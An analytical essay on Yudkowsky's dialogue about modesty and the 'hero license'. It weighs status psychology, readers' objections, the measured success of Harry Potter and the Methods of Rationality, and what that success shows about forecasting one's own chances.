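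The chapter gives a second reason for modesty's appeal, which Yudkowsky calls *anxious underconfidence*, a fear of failure out of proportion to its consequences. He describes someone who liked physics but planned to become a nurse because success seemed certain, and a job-seeker who thought he needed three months of study before an interview he could have just tried. Yudkowsky estimates that when he gives this kind of advice in person, he tells people to be more ambitious about 90% of the time and less confident about 10% of the time. This is his own impression, and the people who seek his advice may not be typical.

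Fear of failure could also make people discourage others. Yudkowsky imagines someone who tries to juggle three balls and drops them. They can conclude that they juggle badly, or they can decide that nobody can juggle three balls and smile at the young fools still trying. If Pat had once written an unsuccessful fan story, he might talk as he does for this reason, without wanting to defend Nonjon's rank.

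### What psychologists have found

Anderson and Spataro (2005), in *Misperceiving Your Place*, argued that members of a group may collectively punish people who think they rank higher than they do. They added that people who underestimate their place can also lose standing, because they fail to use the influence they have.

Anderson, Ames and Gosling tested the first idea in *Punishing Hubris* (2008). They compared how members of laboratory groups saw their own status with how other members saw it, ran an experiment that manipulated whether someone overrated their own status, and studied groups outside the laboratory. People who overrated their status were liked less and paid less for their work. Most people judged their own status very accurately. *Knowing your place* (2006) also argued that such judgements are highly accurate, and suggested that people avoid overrating themselves so that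 the group will keep accepting them.

These findings fit part of the Stranger's theory, that most people keep close track of rank and dislike those who claim too much of it. But the studies concern a person's *present* standing, and Eliezer-2010 doesn't overrate his. He admits that he can't name any fan fiction awards, that he never expects to write as well as Gaiman, and that he isn't good enough to write children's books. The Stranger's theory also requires that people react to a hope of future success as if it were a claim to present rank. None of these studies tested that, or whether people who take offence give lower estimates of success.

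Another result seems at first to go against the theory. PsyPost's *Why are people overconfident so often* reports that researchers asked students which names and terms on a list they recognised. Some were real (Robespierre, the Lusitania) and others were invented ("Queen Shaddock", "Windemere Wild"). The students who claimed to recognise the most invented names had the highest status in their groups at the end of the semester. Anderson, who also worked on this study, described them as the most beloved.

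The two sets of findings are compatible, because claiming knowledge is different from claiming rank. The other students thought these people were terrific, not overconfident. Eliezer-2010, by contrast, states a high chance of success while openly admitting that he lacks the knowledge Pat expects, so Pat would have reason to doubt him even if neither of them cared about status.

### Other reasons to ask for a license

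The dialogue has 83 comments on GreaterWrong, and several defend Pat's question. One reader wrote that Pat is predicting future performance from past performance, not demanding a hero license. Another argued that status is itself evidence, because nearly everyone wants it in some circle and it helps with many other goals, so people who have little of it may not be very good at getting what they want. This reader thought the argument worked poorly against Yudkowsky, who had gained a good deal of status in the circles he cared about. The argument is also weak against newcomers, because earning status in a field takes time even for people with great ability.

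One reader made a more specific objection about the measure of success. Whether *Methods* becomes the most reviewed story depends on reviewers, whose opinions depend partly on the community's hierarchy, so a forecaster should take that hierarchy into account. The reader noted that it matters less if most reviewers come from outside the fan community, and less still if the goal is to teach people to think better. The reader also suspected that the idea of status regulation had caused the mistake, by making any argument that mentions status look like a put-down. This seems right about several of Pat's questions, since an author who wants many reviews should know which sites recommend stories, whatever Pat's reasons for asking.

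Other readers asked who loses when an attempt fails. One thought the best answer to "how come you think you're good enough to do this?" was silence, since people who aren't tricking anyone out of resources don't need permission to try something that might fail. Another replied that silence isn't enough when an investor or a philanthropist asks. Before deciding whether to help someone, a third wanted some sign, which took effort or money to give, that the person had thought their plan through. A fourth asked whether Yudkowsky would abolish medical and legal licensing.

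Yudkowsky wrote *Methods* in his off hours and asked Pat for nothing, so Pat had no stake that entitled him to an answer. But MIRI asks donors for money, and they may reasonably want to know why they should fund its researchers rather than someone else. That justifies asking for evidence of competence, though it doesn't excuse Maude's arguments.

One reader accepts that Pat is defending a status order but argues that the order is worth defending because it rewards completed work. At a party, someone who describes the great book he is going to write can draw attention away from authors who have finished good ones, because he can claim any quality he likes for an unwritten book. To an author like Nonjon, this would be like a threat to cut his salary. But Eliezer-2010 is a poor target for this defence, because he hides his screen, avoids saying what he hopes for, and gives his 10% only because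 the Stranger asks for it.

The same reader thought Maude might be worried about bystanders. Many people cannot tell which parts of science deserve their trust, so they trust either all of it or none. If they hear that amateurs can outdo experts, they may conclude they can believe whatever they like. This worry would explain why Maude defends institutions so stubbornly, and it has nothing to do with Eliezer-2010's rank.

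Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, could explain some of the same behaviour. The reader who proposed this explanation imagined a choice between a certain $1,000 and a 1-in-100 chance of $1 million. The gamble is worth $10,000 on average, but most people would take the certain money. Similarly, they might never start a novel that had a 90% chance of failing. This could explain why people abandon their own plans, and it is close to Yudkowsky's anxious underconfidence. It explains Pat's behaviour less well, since Pat loses nothing if *Methods* fails.

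The same reader complained that status can explain almost anything. It could explain deference to experts as respect for the hierarchy, and constant challenges to experts as an attempt to look like their equals. The dialogue is open to this criticism, especially when the Stranger says of people like Maude that "there's always something". Yudkowsky's chapter makes a claim that is easier to check. He says people often accuse others of overconfidence for trying to do much better than their reference class, but rarely accuse anyone of underconfidence for doing worse than their own record would predict. If critics cared only about accuracy, they should object to both mistakes. A researcher could count such accusations, though an imbalance might also arise because overconfident people attract more attention.

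After finishing the dialogue, Raemon, the reader who had got bored halfway through, worried that it drew too much attention to status, whereas the book had made him ask when a field was likely to be inadequate. Mowshowitz replied that readers need to look at status for a while to see what drives most modesty arguments, and can then ignore those arguments and examine the project itself. Raemon was not convinced. He compared the dialogue to telling somebody "If you did X, I wouldn't blame you", which makes them wonder whether they deserve blame. He thought a long explanation of why status arguments don't matter could likewise leave readers thinking about status, but that the book and the dialogue together probably struck the right balance.

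## What the story's success does and does not prove

According to the Stranger, by early 2014 *Methods* ranks first in reviews, has 15 million page views, has been translated, and has brought an olympiad gold medallist to MIRI's workshops. Fans have also recorded an audiobook without the author's help and formed groups at many universities, and 6,000 people subscribe to the story's Reddit forum. Yudkowsky was describing what had really happened by then, so his readers, unlike Pat, know that the Stranger's account is true.

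### The record of *Methods*

By early 2017 the story had nearly 33,000 reviews on FanFiction.Net, according to the article *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* on Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture. It seems to have lost first place at some point, because a reader of the dialogue reported that Colubrina's *Rebuilding* had more reviews. The reader did not know when it had overtaken *Methods*. This does not contradict the Stranger, who was talking only about early 2014.

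The number of reviews is an odd measure of success. Readers can review each chapter separately, and *Methods* has 122 chapters. Yudkowsky also encouraged readers to leave reviews. In a note to chapter 18, two months after he began, he thanked them for more than 3,000. He added that *My Immortal*, which is notorious as one of the worst pieces of fan fiction ever written, had over 11,000, and that they surely wouldn't want people to think it was the better story.

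Page views give a rough idea of how many people read the story. It had about 100 chapters by early 2014, so if each reader opened every chapter once, 15 million views would mean 150,000 readers. The true number would be higher because many people must have given up early, but lower because others read it twice. The *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* page in Scene Wiki's index to the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a 2025 post by the blogger Scott Alexander that puts the readership at hundreds of thousands.

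Some of these readers came from outside the community Pat knows. Freethought Blogs' *Review of Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2015) is by someone who otherwise despises fan fiction. Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate Yudkowsky later criticised, had liked one of Yudkowsky's essays but found the others too dull to continue. In a blog post, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2010), he wrote that he had read the first ten chapters and was enjoying them greatly. Pat could not infer much about readers like these from what he knew of fan awards and recommendation sites.

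The story also reached many more olympiad medallists. Mikhail Samin ran a crowdfunding campaign to print it in Russian, and *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* (Samin, 2025) reports that 1,500 winners of Russian or international science olympiads had received copies. Over 60 of them had won medals at the international olympiads in mathematics or informatics. Samin's profile gives the full print run as 21,000 three-volume sets. But he had no time to follow up with the winners, and little had happened since beyond an email to some of them about a fellowship. They had won their medals before they got the book, so the numbers don't show whether it drew them to AI research.

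### Whether readers learned to reason

Eliezer-2010 hopes that readers will pick up the skill of thinking rationally, and none of the Stranger's successes measures that. One reader of the dialogue pointed this out, and added that even "the best book they have ever read" is weaker praise from people who have read few books. Samin's *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR* (2026) reports that over half of those who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10. That is an impressive rating from very able readers, but it measures how much they liked the story, not whether it taught them to think rationally.

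The closest thing to a test is a survey of about 1,180 LessWrong users, reported in *2012 Survey Results*. About a fifth of them had found the forum through *Methods*. Four questions tested reasoning, for example about how much results vary in small samples. People who had come through *Methods* got 64% right, compared with 66% for most other users and 74% for those who had been there since the forum began on an older blog. The two-point gap is too small to mean anything. The comparison also can't isolate the story's effect, since all these people had chosen to spend time on a forum about rationality, and many who had arrived by other routes had probably read *Methods* too.

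A better test would be to give the story to a random half of a group and compare the two halves afterwards. Samin could have done this by delaying a random half of the copies. Nobody seems to have run such a test.

Some readers think the story teaches reasoning badly. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1, who used to teach undergraduates, gives it 1.5 stars out of 5 and says most of its scientific references are wrong. When a professor turns into a cat, Harry protests that she has violated conservation of energy, and that this would destroy "unitarity". But unitarity means the probabilities in quantum mechanics always add up to one, which can be true even if energy isn't conserved. Harry had just watched her levitate his father, which also violates conservation of energy.

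A bigger problem for Yudkowsky's aim is how Harry solves problems. According to su3su2u1, Harry usually looks at something, thinks hard and knows the answer, whereas a scientist would test it. The review is openly hostile, but it praises the story's explanation of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to blame people's behaviour on their character and overlook their situation. The reviewer at Freethought Blogs, who had read the story over more than three years, hardly remembered most of it. Readers can learn from a story and forget where they learned it, but this is still a discouraging sign for a book meant to teach a skill.

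### What Eliezer knew about his book

Even if *Methods* taught nobody anything, its popularity could still vindicate Eliezer-2010's forecast, which rests on his private knowledge of the book he has in mind. Pat distrusts such knowledge because he thinks valid evidence can be communicated. Eliezer answers that no future author of the most reviewed story could meet Pat's standard by appealing to private knowledge. If Pat would reject good and bad private reasons alike, his rejection of a reason doesn't help show whether it is good.

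This is a fair answer, but it gives Pat no reason to raise his estimate. Pat may be right not to take Eliezer's word for it, even if Eliezer is right to believe in his book.

In a 2025 interview with Gretta, Yudkowsky describes foreseeing some parts of *HPMOR* and its reception but not others. He says he wrote some later scenes line by line far in advance, including the one in which a troll kills Hermione. But his outline did not include a long storyline about Hermione's society for heroic witches, which he added because her arrest for attempted murder would otherwise have had no buildup. He also expected readers to see that Professor Quirrell was Voldemort, but many of them came up with other theories. He says the main thing the story taught him as an author is that you are being much less clear than you think.

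Yudkowsky had good private knowledge of some of the book, but he was a poor judge of how readers would understand it, which mattered most for its popularity. Eliezer-2010 does admit that readers' reaction is a large uncertainty.

The Stranger offers the economist John Maynard Keynes as another example. While writing *The General Theory*, Keynes wrote to the playwright George Bernard Shaw that the book would largely revolutionise how the world thought about economics within about ten years. He added that he couldn't expect anyone else to believe this yet. Keynes turned out to be right, and he had put his prediction in writing beforehand. But he was already a famous economist, so Pat would probably have granted him a hero license. His letter is also a selected example, because people rarely quote equally confident letters from authors whose books had no such effect.

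### How far the success should change someone's mind

Pat thinks people should judge their own evidence as an outsider would, by how it sounds rather than how it feels. The Stranger agrees that perfectly unbiased people with the same starting beliefs would end up agreeing, but he thinks success would divide real people further. Someone who knew about Eliezer's hopes in 2010 would know he had picked out this outcome in advance, while someone who heard the story later could not rule out hindsight and might never become as confident.

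Suppose that in 2010 an acquaintance gave a 1% chance to Eliezer being right, so that the story had a 10% chance of success, and a 99% chance to Pat being right, so that it had a 0.1% chance. The story could then succeed in two ways:

Eliezer is right and the story succeeds: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

Pat is right and the story succeeds: 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001

Success was 100 times as likely if Eliezer was right as if he was wrong (a *likelihood ratio* of 100), which almost exactly cancels out the initial odds of 99 to 1 against him. Once the story has succeeded, the acquaintance should therefore give each view about 50%. If Eliezer then announced another project of the same kind, the acquaintance should give it about a 5% chance of success, up from 0.2% before *Methods*.

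The ratio of 100 is a little too high, because Eliezer's 10% covers more than first place, unlike Pat's 0.1%. If Eliezer's chance of first place was 3%, the ratio falls to 30 and the acquaintance ends up at 23%, which is still a large change.

Eliezer has the better argument about what a success would show. Pat at first says that if the story succeeded, an outsider would see Eliezer as just like a lottery winner who had claimed psychic powers. Eliezer replies that we know exactly how lotteries work, so a win gives us no reason to revise the odds. Nobody knows a novel's chances that precisely, so if an event Pat gave 0.1% happens, Pat should suspect his method. Pat says he is happy to concede this because he is so confident that it won't happen.

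But a reader who first sees the forecast in the dialogue cannot make the same update, because Yudkowsky wrote the 10% down after he knew the result. The Stranger admits that Eliezer-2010 would not have thought of his hopes in those terms. Eliezer-2010 would have said afterwards that about 10% of his probability "would have been" on outcomes this good, and he would have worried about hindsight bias. Yudkowsky doesn't point to any forecast he recorded in 2010. *Methods of Rationality predictions*, a collection kept by the writer Gwern Branwen, covers topics from the plot to a possible Hugo award, but it dates from 2012, when the story was already famous.

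Yudkowsky also gave his reasons for choosing Harry Potter after the fact. In a remark quoted in the Wikipedia article *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, he says the plot "spontaneously burped itself into existence" while he was reading a lot of fan fiction. He adds that many readers already knew Rowling's world, but offers this only as the reason he would give if he had to "rationalize it afterward".

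Selection also weakens the evidence from the story's success. Some story has to be the most reviewed, and whoever wrote it could have written a dialogue about the people who doubted them. Authors who privately gave themselves a 10% chance of success and failed have little reason to write one. A reader who has heard of *Methods* only because it became the most reviewed would have heard of some winner whether or not authors can judge their own chances. For that reader, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the story's success is almost no evidence that they can.

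Choosing the best of Yudkowsky's own projects weakens the evidence much less. If he had started ten like this one, the chance of at least one success would be about 65% if each had a 10% chance, and about 1% if each had a 0.1% chance. The ratio would fall from 100 to 65, and the acquaintance who began at 1% would end up at about 40%.

So the people with most reason to change their minds are those who were already following Yudkowsky in 2010. They saw him choose the project, though they didn't hear his 10% estimate. Alexander, one of these followers, says in the post Scene Wiki quotes that he and many others doubted the project at the time, and that it proved them wrong. He is recalling doubts from fifteen years earlier, but he had no obvious reason to invent them, since they reflect badly on his judgment.

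### Luck and quality

The story's success would be better evidence about Eliezer's judgement if good stories reliably became hits. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested a similar question with songs in their Music Lab experiment (2006). About 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors couldn't see other people's choices, so their downloads measured each song's own appeal. The researchers assigned the rest at random to eight separate "worlds", where visitors could see how often others in the same world had downloaded each song.

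Seeing the counts made the popular songs more popular, and different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th when people chose independently came first in one world and 40th in another.

FanFiction.Net also displays the number of reviews and lets readers sort stories by it, so an early lead can grow. Yudkowsky's blog readers could help give him that lead. Many people clearly liked *Methods*, but if we could run 2010 again, it might come fifth or fiftieth. This makes its first place weaker evidence that Eliezer had judged its quality correctly. It also means that he could not have been very confident of first place even if he knew his story was among the best, and his 10% estimate leaves plenty of room for bad luck. We can't tell from an experiment with 48 songs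 whether 10% or 0.1% was closer for a site with 500,000 stories.

### Yudkowsky's other projects

Yudkowsky never published *The Art of Rationality*, the nonfiction book that was Eliezer-2010's real project. MIRI instead released an edited collection of his old blog posts in 2015. He later had a nonfiction bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, but it is about the dangers of AI. The story, his side project, did far better than the book he was taking seriously. This casts some doubt on his ability to tell which of his projects will succeed.

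Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and other technical subjects, was another ambitious attempt. Yudkowsky helped design it and wrote many of its pages, but it never attracted enough other writers, and its developers gave up the original plan in 2017.

MIRI's technical research is harder to judge. su3su2u1 complained that in more than a decade it had published fewer peer-reviewed papers than an average physics student does in graduate school. This is a crude measure, because MIRI released much of its work outside journals. But in 2024 MIRI announced that it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would concentrate on policy and on informing the public. A commenter on the dialogue thought Yudkowsky's greatest achievement was arguably creating a subculture in which people see alignment as worth funding. That achievement, like the success of *Methods*,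 was in persuading people.

Nobody can check Yudkowsky's calibration from these projects, because that would require a probability he had given each one in advance. One great success in a handful of attempts is roughly what someone with a 10% chance each time might expect, but a talented writer could also have that record while being quite wrong about his chances in other fields.

In 2010, Pat could name only two groups working on alignment, the dialogue's second example. By 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other AI companies had their own alignment teams, and researchers at universities, nonprofits and the UK's AI Security Institute were also working on it. This supports Eliezer-2010's claim that the problem was neglected, because many capable people later found useful work to do. Much of the growth came only after AI systems had become powerful. Maude said funders were waiting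 for roughly that, but there is no sign that they had planned to wait. Yudkowsky is very pessimistic, as the title of his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows. By his own account, he noticed an important problem early but did not solve it.

### Whether to try

An author also has to decide what to do, and a project that will probably fail can still be worth starting. Eliezer-2010 dismisses Pat's worries as thoughts that he can predict won't have helped if he succeeds. Wondering whether he is as good as Nonjon, for instance, doesn't improve any of his chapters. Pat objects that such thoughts help by stopping people from wasting effort on projects that are unlikely to work. The Stranger grants that this sounds very reasonable, but suggests going without such thoughts for a day to see what happens.

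Pat is right about the logic. Eliezer's test covers only cases in which things go well, and fire insurance would fail it too, since it never helps anyone whose house doesn't burn down. Eliezer's advice makes more sense for someone who has already sat down to write. He compares Pat's questions to asking a juggler, while she is juggling, whether she only thinks she can catch. One reader proposed a sensible compromise of thinking about the odds only when not working.

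Another reader asked who had followed the Stranger's advice for longer than a day, and what they had found. Yudkowsky offers no results except his own. One reader began estimating his creative projects' chances after finishing the dialogue, which is the opposite of what the Stranger advises. It helped him, and he concluded that he had been "an idiot" to put off his ideas for so long.

Eliezer-2010 could try *Methods* without committing much to it. He could write it quickly without using much mental energy, he published it in chapters, and he says he will give up if it doesn't work the first time. Within two months, he could tell from those 3,000 reviews that people wanted more.

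The freedom to stop early can make an unlikely project worth trying. Suppose a two-month trial takes one unit of effort and finishing the story takes another 30, while a success is worth 500 units and a failure nothing. With a 1% chance of success, the average return is 5 units, far less than the 31 an author spends by committing to the whole project. Now suppose the author continues only if early readers are enthusiastic, as they are for every story that would succeed and 5% of those that would fail. The average effort falls to about 2.8 units, which is less than the average return, so the trial is worth making.

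But if the chance is only 0.1%, as Pat believes, the average return falls to 0.5, less than the roughly 2.5 put in. These numbers are invented, and Eliezer-2010 expects to learn something about his writing speed even if the story fails. Still, the example shows that the odds matter even when a trial is small.

Some trials are expensive. One reader said he would try hard to talk a friend out of quitting a job to become a famous musician, unless the friend was already selling music and talking to a record company. The friend could first test the idea in the evenings, as Yudkowsky did.

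Near the end of the second part, Pat wonders whether Eliezer will claim that his project is so important that even a 0.0001% chance of success would justify it. "I never say that. Ever," Eliezer replies. He is right to refuse, because anyone can imagine a payoff large enough to outweigh any odds, so the argument would justify every grand project equally. But he then needs a reason to think his own chance isn't tiny, which is what Pat has been asking him for.
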